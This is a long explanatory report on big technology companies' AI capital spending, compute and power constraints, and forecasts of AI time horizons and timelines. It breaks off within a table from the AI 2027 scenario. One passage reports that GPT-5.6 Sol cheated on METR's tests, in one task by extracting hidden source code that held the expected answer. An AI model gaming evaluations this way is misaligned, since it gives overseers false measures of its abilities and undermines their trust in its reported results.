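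Wall Street analysts were slow to anticipate the growth in big technology companies' capital spending. Their consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

None of the four companies has given a figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Microsoft expects its spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027, partly because memory costs more, according to 金融界's *微软CFO：预计2027财年下半年资本支出将加速增长 全年资本支出约为1700亿美元* (2026). Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely unless the industry deliberately slows down. Bank of America's estimate for the hyperscalers goes up to $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Those totals would be 37% to 59% above the $730 billion midpoint for 2026, which is slower growth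 than in either of the last two years.

### What the totals include

Only part of this money buys AI chips. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* estimated that AI accounts for roughly 75% of capex at the four companies and Oracle. At that share, the four would spend about $550 billion on AI in 2026. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only 65% of the company's third-quarter capex, and much of the rest goes to warehouses and deliveries. Some of the AI chips are also used for work that has little to do with frontier models. According to Epoch AI, outside estimates from mid-2025 suggested that Meta used about half its chips to choose posts and advertisements.

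Leases make the totals harder to compare. Accountants treat a finance lease like a purchase on credit, and Microsoft adds its full value to capex on the day it starts. They treat an operating lease as ordinary rent, which never appears in capex. In July 2026, Microsoft cut its forecast for the year from $190 billion to $175 billion without changing its plans, according to CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise*. It had raised its estimate of how long its data centres will last from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease on a building expected to last 15 years resembles a purchase because it covers the building's whole life. If the building is expected to last 25 years, the same lease covers only 60% of its life. More of Microsoft's future leases will therefore count as operating leases, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Soars After Results*.

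The four forecasts don't all cover the same kinds of spending. Amazon's $220 billion is cash capex, but the quarterly figures in the table include finance leases. On the table's basis, Amazon had already spent about $179 billion by September. The two measures probably differ by tens of billions of dollars, because otherwise Amazon's spending would have to halve in the last quarter to match its forecast.

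Capex excludes some large obligations. At the end of June, Microsoft had signed $329.1 billion of data-centre leases that had not yet started. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations that had not begun. Meta owns 20% of two data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are together expected to cost $41 billion, and will rent them from 2028 and 2029. Other investors are funding the remaining $33 billion or so.

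Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over its useful life, so a company can report healthy profits while it runs short of cash. Alphabet, for example, depreciates servers over about six years and data centres over seven to 40. If it buys $6 billion of servers, its capital spending rises by $6 billion at once, but its reported costs rise by only about $1 billion a year.

### Spending overtakes cash flow

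Epoch AI compared the cash capex of the four companies and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before investment. From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, capex grew about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If both trends continued, capex would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Epoch left out finance leases because they involve little cash at signing.

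Alphabet, Meta and Amazon all had negative free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch had expected Alphabet to reach that point in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of 2027. Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, partly because of a European fine and the cost of stocking chips for sale. Microsoft's was $18.6 billion. The four companies' combined free cash flow over the 12 months to September was still positive at $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

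The companies can keep spending after crossing this line, since they are profitable and can borrow. The five issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24, and Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. But investors now also influence whether the spending continues. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value the day after its October results, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*.

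The companies could also cut back quickly. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told investors that if demand changes, the company can slow its purchases of servers, which are its largest cost. A capital spending plan for 2027 is therefore much less certain than a building already under construction.

### From dollars to chips

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which 12 million to 16 million were probably running. The total had tripled in a year. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that new capacity was growing about 2.5 times a year.

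If the stock tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents in 2025, about 13 million were added that year. Multiplying that by 2.5 gives a rough forecast of 33 million added in 2026, which would bring the stock to 53 million.

An estimate based on spending is similar. Epoch AI expected worldwide AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026. A data centre with GB200 chips costs $31,000 per H100-equivalent, so $1 trillion would buy about 32 million H100-equivalents, and the four companies' $550 billion would buy about 18 million. The estimates match partly by luck, because spending was below the $1 trillion rate early in the year, while some chips cost less than GB200s for the same speed.

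The two methods give different estimates for 2027. Another 2.5-fold rise would mean 83 million new H100-equivalents, but the forecast capex growth of 37% to 59% won't pay for that many unless chips become cheaper much faster than usual. AI chips have historically provided about 30% more computing power per dollar each year. At that rate, the forecast spending would buy 1.8 to 2.1 times as much new capacity as in 2026. The same calculation would have underestimated growth in 2025, when capex grew about 70% and new capacity grew 2.7-fold, so a 2.5-fold rise is still possible. However, the spending forecasts suggest that growth in new compute will slow in 2027.

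### How long the labs can outgrow the world

Frontier labs' compute can grow faster than the world's total for a while if the labs take a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The share was still less than half with xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta included. The rest served smaller developers, cloud customers and uses such as advertising, biology and robotics.

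In May 2026, Epoch worked out how long this room for growth might last. Suppose the two leading labs start with 20% of world compute and quadruple their compute each year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The labs' share of the world's compute doubles in about 2.5 years and passes 80% in five. Soon after that, the labs would need more than all the compute in the world, so their compute growth would have to slow to the growth rate of total production.

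The answer depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates. The first row of the table uses Epoch's rates, and the other rows show what happens if either rate is lower. OpenAI's plan for about 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027 implies its power capacity will grow 2.5 times a year. Its compute has recently grown about a third faster than its power, so if that continues, its compute would grow 3.3 times a year.

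| Labs' growth per year | World growth per year | Years for the share to double to 40% | Years to reach 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 4 times | 2.5 times | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 3.3 times | 3 times | 7.3 | 17 |
| 3.3 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 | 5.8 |

A slowdown in world production would therefore constrain the labs sooner than Epoch's example suggests, unless the labs slow down too. They would struggle to get more compute well before they used 100% of the world's supply, because long-term contracts tie up much of it and Google and Meta need their own chips. Labs can outbid other users, as Anthropic did when it rented Colossus 1 from a competitor, but that drives up the price. When Epoch wrote in May 2026, hourly chip rental prices had already risen by about 30% that year.

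Epoch estimates that once the labs use most of the world's compute, capital spending would have to more than double each year, even with better chips, to keep their compute growing fourfold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, doubling gives $8 trillion in 2030, the same as Aschenbrenner's forecast for that year. Epoch's "more than double" is cautious, because spending would have to triple if chips improve by only 30% a year. Epoch puts $1 trillion at almost 1% of the world's yearly output, so $8 trillion would be 7% or 8% of today's. It concludes that this growth in spending is feasible only if AI itself dramatically speeds up economic growth.

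Labs with fast-rising revenue could cause more compute to be produced, so the growth rate of the world's compute may depend partly on theirs. That may well have happened in 2026, when guidance for capital spending rose by about $90 billion during the year. But a rise of only 78% in annual capital spending turned free cash flow negative at three of the four largest buyers.

### Longer lead times

Spending also takes a long time to produce usable compute. Epoch AI forecasts that delays will push OpenAI's trillion-dollar stock of compute from about 2030 to about 2035. This forecast depends on lead time, the time from deciding to build compute to using it. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lead time at each scale of investment.

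| Main constraint | A lab's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

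Because Epoch assumed that investors wait for the returns on each expansion, the delays add up. It put OpenAI's compute in 2025 at over $15 billion, growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate, reaching $1 trillion takes a little over five yearly steps. If each tenfold increase adds a year of delay, each 2.2-fold step, which is about a third of a tenfold increase, takes about four months longer than the one before. The extra waits of about four months, eight months, a year and so on total roughly five years.

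The result is sensitive to the assumed delay. Epoch says lead times may grow by only four months for each tenfold increase, in which case the same calculation gives a delay of under two years and a date before 2033.

Epoch considered several ways to prevent a slowdown but doubted that they would be enough. Better benchmarks might convince investors before a product is on sale. Developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and a government could pay for a crash programme. Automation might eventually speed up construction.

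### What happened in 2026

The labs did not slow down in 2026. OpenAI expected its compute spending to roughly triple, when Epoch's calculation assumed growth of 2.2 times.

OpenAI was also closer to $1 trillion than the calculation assumed. The $15 billion starting point is about what OpenAI paid for compute in a year, but at $38 billion per gigawatt, the 1.9 gigawatts it was using at the end of 2025 would have cost $72 billion to build. The roughly 5.5 gigawatts that forecasters expected a year later would cost about $210 billion. If OpenAI grew to 24 gigawatts by the end of 2030, as its spending projections could allow, its compute would cost about $910 billion to build. The end of 2030 is much closer to Epoch's date without delays than to 2035, but reaching 24 gigawatts by then depends on spending that OpenAI may not be able to afford.

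Cloud companies ran into delays. Microsoft told investors in July to expect over $50 billion of capex in the next quarter but spent $45.2 billion, according to Martin, in *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*. Other companies were late delivering capacity that Microsoft planned to rent. Microsoft therefore cut its 2026 spending forecast by another $5 billion and moved that spending into 2027, according to Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?*. IREN, a smaller AI cloud company, postponed its target of more than $4 billion in annualised revenue into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026).

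These delays lasted months rather than years, and other parts of the process got faster. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft nearly halved the time from receiving new AI chips to using them in its largest regions (Microsoft, 2026). It added a gigawatt of capacity in the last three months of that period.

The labs probably avoided the longer lead times because they rent buildings that landlords had started years earlier. Suppliers also committed money well before they saw returns, whereas Epoch had assumed that investors would be cautious. A lab can keep renting finished capacity only while it uses a modest share of what the world builds. If OpenAI and Anthropic come to use most of the world's compute, they will have to wait for new power plants and chip factories. Epoch's two arguments are therefore compatible, and the time to watch for a slowdown is probably 2028 or later rather than 2026.

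### Memory, packaging and power

Factory capacity limits how many AI chips can be made, however much companies spend. Each chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor running. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of this memory. TSMC does most of the advanced packaging, the process that joins the memory to the processor. A shortage of processors, memory or packaging capacity delays the finished chips.

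Memory was the clearest shortage in 2026, and it raised prices. Microsoft named higher memory and storage costs as a reason for its spending in the third quarter, according to *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Higher memory prices raise capex without adding compute, so some of the growth in the capex totals is inflation, though the companies don't say how much.

Chip suppliers can expand only slowly. Their factories depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which take 12 to 18 months to arrive, according to Epoch AI. Installing and fine-tuning the machines brings the total time for an upgrade to about two years. TSMC made the equivalent of one to two million H100s in 2024. Epoch expected a $300 billion investment by a single lab to need tens or hundreds of millions of chips, too many for existing factories.

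Power could become an even tighter limit. A gigawatt can power GB200 chips equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, so the 33 million H100-equivalents added in 2026 would need about 27 gigawatts. Adding 83 million in 2027 would take nearly 70 gigawatts, or around 14% of American electricity output by Aschenbrenner's ratio. Newer chips would lower that figure, and the data centres are spread around the world, but grid connections and gas turbines can take up to seven years to secure. Microsoft expects its total capacity to double in two years, far slower than the world's stock of compute has been growing.

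In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* how large a single training run each of the same limits would allow by 2030. Power was the tightest constraint, at about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Chip production, limited mainly by packaging and memory, would allow 9 × 10^29, and training data 2 × 10^30. Delays in passing data between chips would become the limit only at 3 × 10^31. Epoch concluded that a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute, would probably be feasible.

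Such a run would take about 54 gigawatts of GB200 chips running for 100 days, or 27 gigawatts in the faster 8-bit format. That is about the size of the largest site in 2030 if the recent trend in power continues. The study's forecast of one- to five-gigawatt sites by 2030 has held up reasonably well, since Amazon's New Carlisle passed one gigawatt in 2026. But the study covered what would be physically possible and left open whether anyone would pay for it. Two years later, money looks at least as likely as power to be the limit.

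### If spending stops growing

The world's stock of compute would keep increasing even if spending stopped growing. The table shows this stock at the end of each year, in millions of H100-equivalents. The last two columns assume that chips provide 30% more computing power per dollar each year, and all three columns ignore chips that wear out.

| Year | New capacity grows 2.5 times a year | Spending grows 37% a year after 2026 | Spending stays flat after 2026 |
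|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| 2027 | 137 | 113 | 97 |
| 2028 | 345 | 218 | 153 |
| 2029 | 866 | 407 | 226 |

If spending stays flat, the stock of compute would still quadruple from 2026 to 2029. That would leave it at about a quarter of the size it would reach on the trend of 2.5-fold growth a year, which would make it 16 times its 2026 size. How much this would delay new capabilities depends on how much algorithmic progress needs extra compute.

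Companies can also get more from the chips they have. Microsoft says it quadrupled the work its Copilot assistant handles on its infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Meta expects to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient to run within a year, according to Fitzgerald. These are the companies' claims about single products, and Meta's is a forecast to investors worried about the cost. But if a lab uses half its compute to serve users and makes that work twice as efficient, it can serve the same users with a quarter of its chips and increase its research compute by half. In practice, some of that gain would go to serving new users attracted by cheaper models.

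## A forecast in which slower compute growth delays capabilities

How much a compute slowdown would delay AI depends largely on how researchers find better algorithms. If they find them mainly by running experiments on chips, a shortage of compute slows both training and algorithmic progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) make this assumption in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. Using OpenAI's spending plans, they forecast that AI would complete one-month software tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than if the past trend continued.

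METR's 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or 3.3-fold growth a year. OpenAI's compute for research and training, excluding the chips that serve users, grew at nearly the same steady rate from 2018 to 2025.

### Why the two growth rates are proportional

The model uses four quantities that change over time:

- Y, the 50% time horizon;
- C, the compute that goes into training a model;
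- E, the compute that goes into experiments (not the E of the scaling law);
- A, a multiplier for better algorithms, so that A × C is effective compute.

In the first equation, the time horizon depends only on effective compute. F can be any smooth function.

Y = F(A × C)

The second equation is a standard economic model of how research produces ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve. The positive parameters λ and β set how much additional experiments help and how quickly new ideas become harder to find, respectively. Researchers do not appear in the equation, so compute is the only limit on algorithmic progress. This assumption excludes AI that speeds up its own research.

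The result follows in four steps.

1. Divide the second equation by A. The growth rate of algorithms is then proportional to E^λ / A^β. If algorithms improve very quickly, the bottom of the fraction outgrows the top and progress slows. If they improve slowly, progress speeds up. The rate settles where top and bottom grow equally fast, which gives: growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E. At recent growth rates, half of this adjustment takes only months.
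2. From the first equation, growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A). Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.
3. Assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of total research compute. All three then grow at the same rate, g, and growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.
4. From 2019 to 2025, the growth rates of Y and of compute were both roughly constant, so γ must have been constant too. That makes F a power law, and the growth rate of the horizon is a fixed multiple of g.

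Halving g therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. These rates are logarithmic, so going from quadrupling compute each year to doubling it halves its growth rate. If horizons had been doubling every seven months, they would then double every 14 months.

The estimated constants fit the history reasonably well. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. The fixed multiple is then 0.454 × (1 + 0.95), or about 0.89, so horizons should grow slightly more slowly than compute.

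The fourth step is the riskiest because it treats two trends that rose together for several years as cause and effect. Other inputs also rose, including OpenAI's staff, which grew about 1.6-fold a year. When Whitfill and colleagues add staff numbers to the model and assume they keep growing, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The assumption of constant shares is also doubtful. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, while its research spending rose. If training compute stopped growing and experiments continued at the same pace, horizons would grow about half as fast under the formula in step 2. In 2025, measured horizons grew faster than the old trend, so algorithms must have improved more quickly than the model predicts.

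### The test on Llama and Qwen

If F is a power law, horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes should form a straight line for any fixed set of algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family contains models of several sizes that the developer trained with almost the same methods. They ran METR's tasks on Llama, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated Qwen's horizons from its scores on other benchmarks.

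The analysis used 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. After each combination of family and benchmark was allowed its own starting level, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation. The largest models fell below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the larger models with less text relative to their size. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 94.9%. Developers of the models in METR's sample probably kept the ratio of text to model size closer to constant. With γ at 0.454, ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

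Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this decisive, since it covers only two families and some flattening remains. The test also can't check the second equation, in which experiments drive algorithmic progress, because it holds algorithms fixed. About half of the predicted slowdown comes from that link.

An alternative version of the forecast accounts for this flattening by letting γ fall as compute grows. AI then reaches 50% reliability on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two, because each further gain takes a larger multiple of compute.

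The same slope gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. With γ at 0.454, effective compute must grow about 14-fold a year for horizons to grow 3.3-fold. Physical training compute grew a little under fourfold a year, so better algorithms account for the remaining factor of about 3.5. That matches an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues, but the agreement is weak evidence because the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37 times a year.

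### How seven years of delay build up

To estimate OpenAI's past research compute, Whitfill and colleagues took its spending from tax filings and Epoch AI data. They converted dollars to FLOP by guessing which chips OpenAI used, what they cost and how much of their capacity it used. For the future, they used OpenAI's forecasts to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate, and that computing power per dollar would keep improving as it had since 2018. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then slows.

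A simplified example shows how this leads to a long delay. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Doubling every seven months would take that to 40 hours, a working week, at the start of 2028. The example assumes that the 80% horizon is 10 hours at that point and that compute growth then falls to a quarter of its old rate. Each doubling would then take 28 months, 21 months longer than before. The table shows the wait from the start of 2028 until models can complete a one-month task (160 working hours).

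| Reliability | Horizon at the start of 2028 | Doublings needed | Wait at the old pace | Wait after the slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 2 | 14 months | 56 months | 3.5 years |
| 80% | 10 hours | 4 | 28 months | 112 months | 7 years |

These delays are close to the paper's. At 50% reliability, its forecast for one-month tasks moves from 2029 to 2033, and at 80% reliability it moves back seven years. The example is cruder than the paper's forecast. One-week tasks at 50% reliability arrive on time in the example but two years late in the paper. Still, the example shows that harder milestones are delayed more because more of the doublings they need come after the slowdown.

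The delay therefore depends heavily on when compute growth slows and by how much. OpenAI has since raised its projected compute and infrastructure spending for 2026–2030 to $856 billion. If that spending starts at $50 billion in 2026 and grows at a constant rate, it grows by about 65% a year. With chips that provide 30% to 40% more computing power per dollar each year, compute would grow 2.1- to 2.3-fold a year, and horizons would double every 10 to 11 months. In the example, this slower pace from the start of 2027 would delay one-month tasks at 80% reliability by less than two years, provided that spending keeps growing by about 65% a year through 2031. A seven-year delay would require spending growth to come closer to a halt.

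### Horizons outgrow the trend

Measured horizons have also grown faster than the paper's trend. In January 2026, METR (2026) updated its estimates using more tasks. The table compares a seven-month doubling time starting from GPT-4 with results reported by Lee (2026) in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* and METR's later result for Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5's horizon is longer in this table than in METR's earlier estimate.

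| Model | Date | Measured 50% horizon | Seven-month trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 2.1 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (when METR published the result) | At least 16 hours | 2.9 hours |

*METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, that growth would require compute to grow about as fast, but OpenAI's compute only quadrupled each year. The post attributes the extra speed to reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes a sizable share of compute.

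If that is right, the earlier relationship between compute and horizons could return, but models would start from longer horizons. Two extra doublings before the start of 2028 would cut the seven-year delay in the example to 3.5 years.

It is hard to tell whether growth has slowed, because METR has too few long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite would take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Even the 12-hour result for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

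Cheating made the next measurement less reliable. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had run with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon is either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR treats the cheating, and METR does not endorse either number. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on five selected tasks.

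METR's next large update came on November 20, 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results on AI research skills, which its title also describes as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the new version includes much longer tasks and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did much worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

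### How far to trust the horizons

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late 2026, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which supports models that rely on the growth rate. The horizons themselves are less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3, which would change the delay in the example above by about two years.

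Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether equal multiples of task length are equally hard to achieve. He refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes, then rises steadily, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the growth between GPT-4 and o1 was in the easier range, so a forecast that averages over those years may expect too much from future compute. The 18-fold rise from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6 was in the harder range, which makes the recent speed-up look more impressive.

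Horizons on real work are much shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents complete internal research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four- to eight-hour tasks. A METR-style curve through each month's two points gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, although those values lie well outside the range of the data.

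Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* similarly criticizes forecasts that extrapolate METR's chart. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predict. If the 80% horizon is roughly 16 minutes, one-month research tasks at that reliability are still more than nine doublings away, and a compute slowdown would delay every doubling that remained when it began.

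Evidence from Anthropic weighs against this forecast. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and ruled out extra compute as the cause. METR's best guess is that AI's help with research, which Whitfill and colleagues' model excludes, explains most of the speed-up. However, Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning from the public report.

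### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast slowdown on OpenAI's plans. *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) bases its slowdown on what investors could plausibly pay for a single training system. The cost figures cover the whole system, including buildings, and the last column assumes a 3.5-month training run.

| Year | Training system | Cost | Peak speed (FLOP per second) | Training run (FLOP) |
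|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s, for GPT-4 | Not given | 7 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | $4–5 billion | 10^20 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips at Abilene | $22–28 billion | 1.1 × 10^21 | 4 × 10^27 |
| 2028 | Projection | $140 billion | 1.5 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^28 |

From 2022 to 2026, the speed of training systems grows 3.55-fold a year and their cost grows 2.35-fold. At that rate, a 2030 system would cost $770 billion, which Nesov thinks nobody will pay unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If spending stops rising, growth will come only from better chips, which improve performance per dollar about 1.4-fold a year. In his projection, training systems become 2,000 times faster from 2022 to 2028, and another 2,000-fold increase at the slower rate would take until about 2050. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a fall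 in annual growth from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold would lengthen the doubling time of horizons from seven months to 26, close to the 28 months in the example.

His figures have been fairly accurate so far. Abilene reached the computing power he expected in November 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, at a somewhat higher cost of $31.2 billion. At Epoch's price, $140 billion would buy about 3.7 gigawatts of IT power. If the record IT power for a single site keeps doubling every ten months, it will pass that level in mid-2028.

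Readers who replied to the essay mostly accepted the slowdown but disputed its size and timing. One expected compute growth to slow by 2029 but progress to become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032, because labs take time to learn to use the compute they have. Another estimated compute growth from chip supply. If chip output grows 1.3-fold a year and hardware improves 1.2-fold, compute grows 1.56-fold a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase takes about 17 years instead of 22.

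Both also pointed out that Nvidia's high profit margins could shrink, which would make compute cheaper. Nesov answered that removing the margins would cut a system's cost by at most 60% and save less than three years. The disagreement is mainly about how fast computing power per dollar can improve over two decades, and no evidence from 2026 can settle that.

### Running out of text

Nesov also expected training text to run short. Many current models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of the network for each token. They need less compute but more text to reach a given quality. For a model that uses 1/32 of its network for each token, Nesov estimated that the best 2026 run would need 400 trillion tokens. The largest disclosed training sets held 36 trillion to 40 trillion, and developers can train a model on the same text about five times with little loss. A run on the 2028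 system would need 1,400 trillion, or about 14 passes over 100 trillion tokens, which he thought would probably not work well.

He doubted that reasoning training could fill the gap. In a study he cited, models with this training did better than the original models when given a few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. That suggests the training mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. He said more compute might change this and expected the answer to be clear by 2028.

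OpenAI has since published data relevant to both points, measuring how well successive models predict text after their initial training. TheZvi discusses the data in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Prediction improved little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and then improved a lot from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. The later improvement is evidence against a data wall so far, though developers have not yet done training runs as large as those that worried Nesov.

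The flat period is evidence against his other doubt. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the measured horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. If text prediction barely improved, most of that 90-fold gain came from later training and better use of the model. However, OpenAI used only a small amount of test text, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact.

### A forecast from revenue

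In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) forecast a much harder milestone, the automation of all work that people can do remotely. His median was about 20 years, and he gave a 30% chance that it would happen within ten.

He first estimates the value of that work. Americans in jobs that they could do from home earn about $7.4 trillion a year. Scaling this up to the world economy gives about $30 trillion, which he reduces to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs. He calculates that Nvidia's yearly revenue would reach that sum in seven to eight years if it keeps growing exponentially. But since early 2023, its annualized revenue had grown linearly, by about $20 billion each quarter, and at that rate it would take centuries to reach $20 trillion.

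Erdil chooses a path in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles. If the first doubling takes one year, the fourth takes almost three and the seventh more than eight. His precedent is the internet industry, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly. His result depends on this assumed slowdown, since the same method gives under ten years without it.

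The labs' revenue growth did not slow in 2026. OpenAI expected to triple its revenue to $36 billion, and Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from under $9 billion in November 2025 to $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. This is evidence for the faster path, though internet revenue also doubled yearly for a decade before its growth slowed.

Erdil also found that the industry earned only about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, and that this had not risen as models improved. That still fits OpenAI, which earned about $11,000 per H100-equivalent in 2025, based on its average fleet that year, and would earn about the same in 2026 if it reaches 5.5 gigawatts. At $10,000 each, earning $20 trillion a year would take two billion H100-equivalents. The world would have that many in 2030 if new capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, but only in the late 2030s if spending stayed flat after 2026.

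Revenue also lags capability, because companies take time to adopt new technology. An AI system could complete month-long research projects years before businesses paid trillions of dollars for its work.

People with shorter timelines mainly dispute Erdil's view that AI cannot greatly speed up its own development without much more compute. He argues that research is about as hard to automate as other remote work, and that the need for experiments and data would hold back even a vast number of AI researchers. He admits that these arguments are "not very strong". If they are wrong, he puts the odds of a runaway improvement in software at about even. Overall, he gave a 10% chance that within ten years algorithmic progress would run ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of compute no more than doubled.

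## AI 2027: a forecast in which AI speeds up its own research

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes a runaway acceleration in software within three years, which Erdil thought unlikely within ten. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group run by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote it as a story about a fictional leading company, OpenBrain. In the story, AI systems take over OpenBrain's coding in March 2027 and the rest of its research by August. By December, the company has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

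### The compute behind the scenario

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. Each year, chips would do 1.35 times as much work per unit of area, and factories would produce 1.65 times as much chip area. He expected packaging and memory to limit production. He assumed that suppliers could double their capacity each year, but that newer designs would be harder to make, offsetting part of the gain. After 2027, a shortage of factories for the processors themselves would slow growth in chip production to about 1.25-fold a year.

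The leading company would use 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027, up from about 5% at the end of 2024, so its compute would grow 3.4-fold a year, faster than the world total. The table shows how Dean expected the company to divide its compute.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
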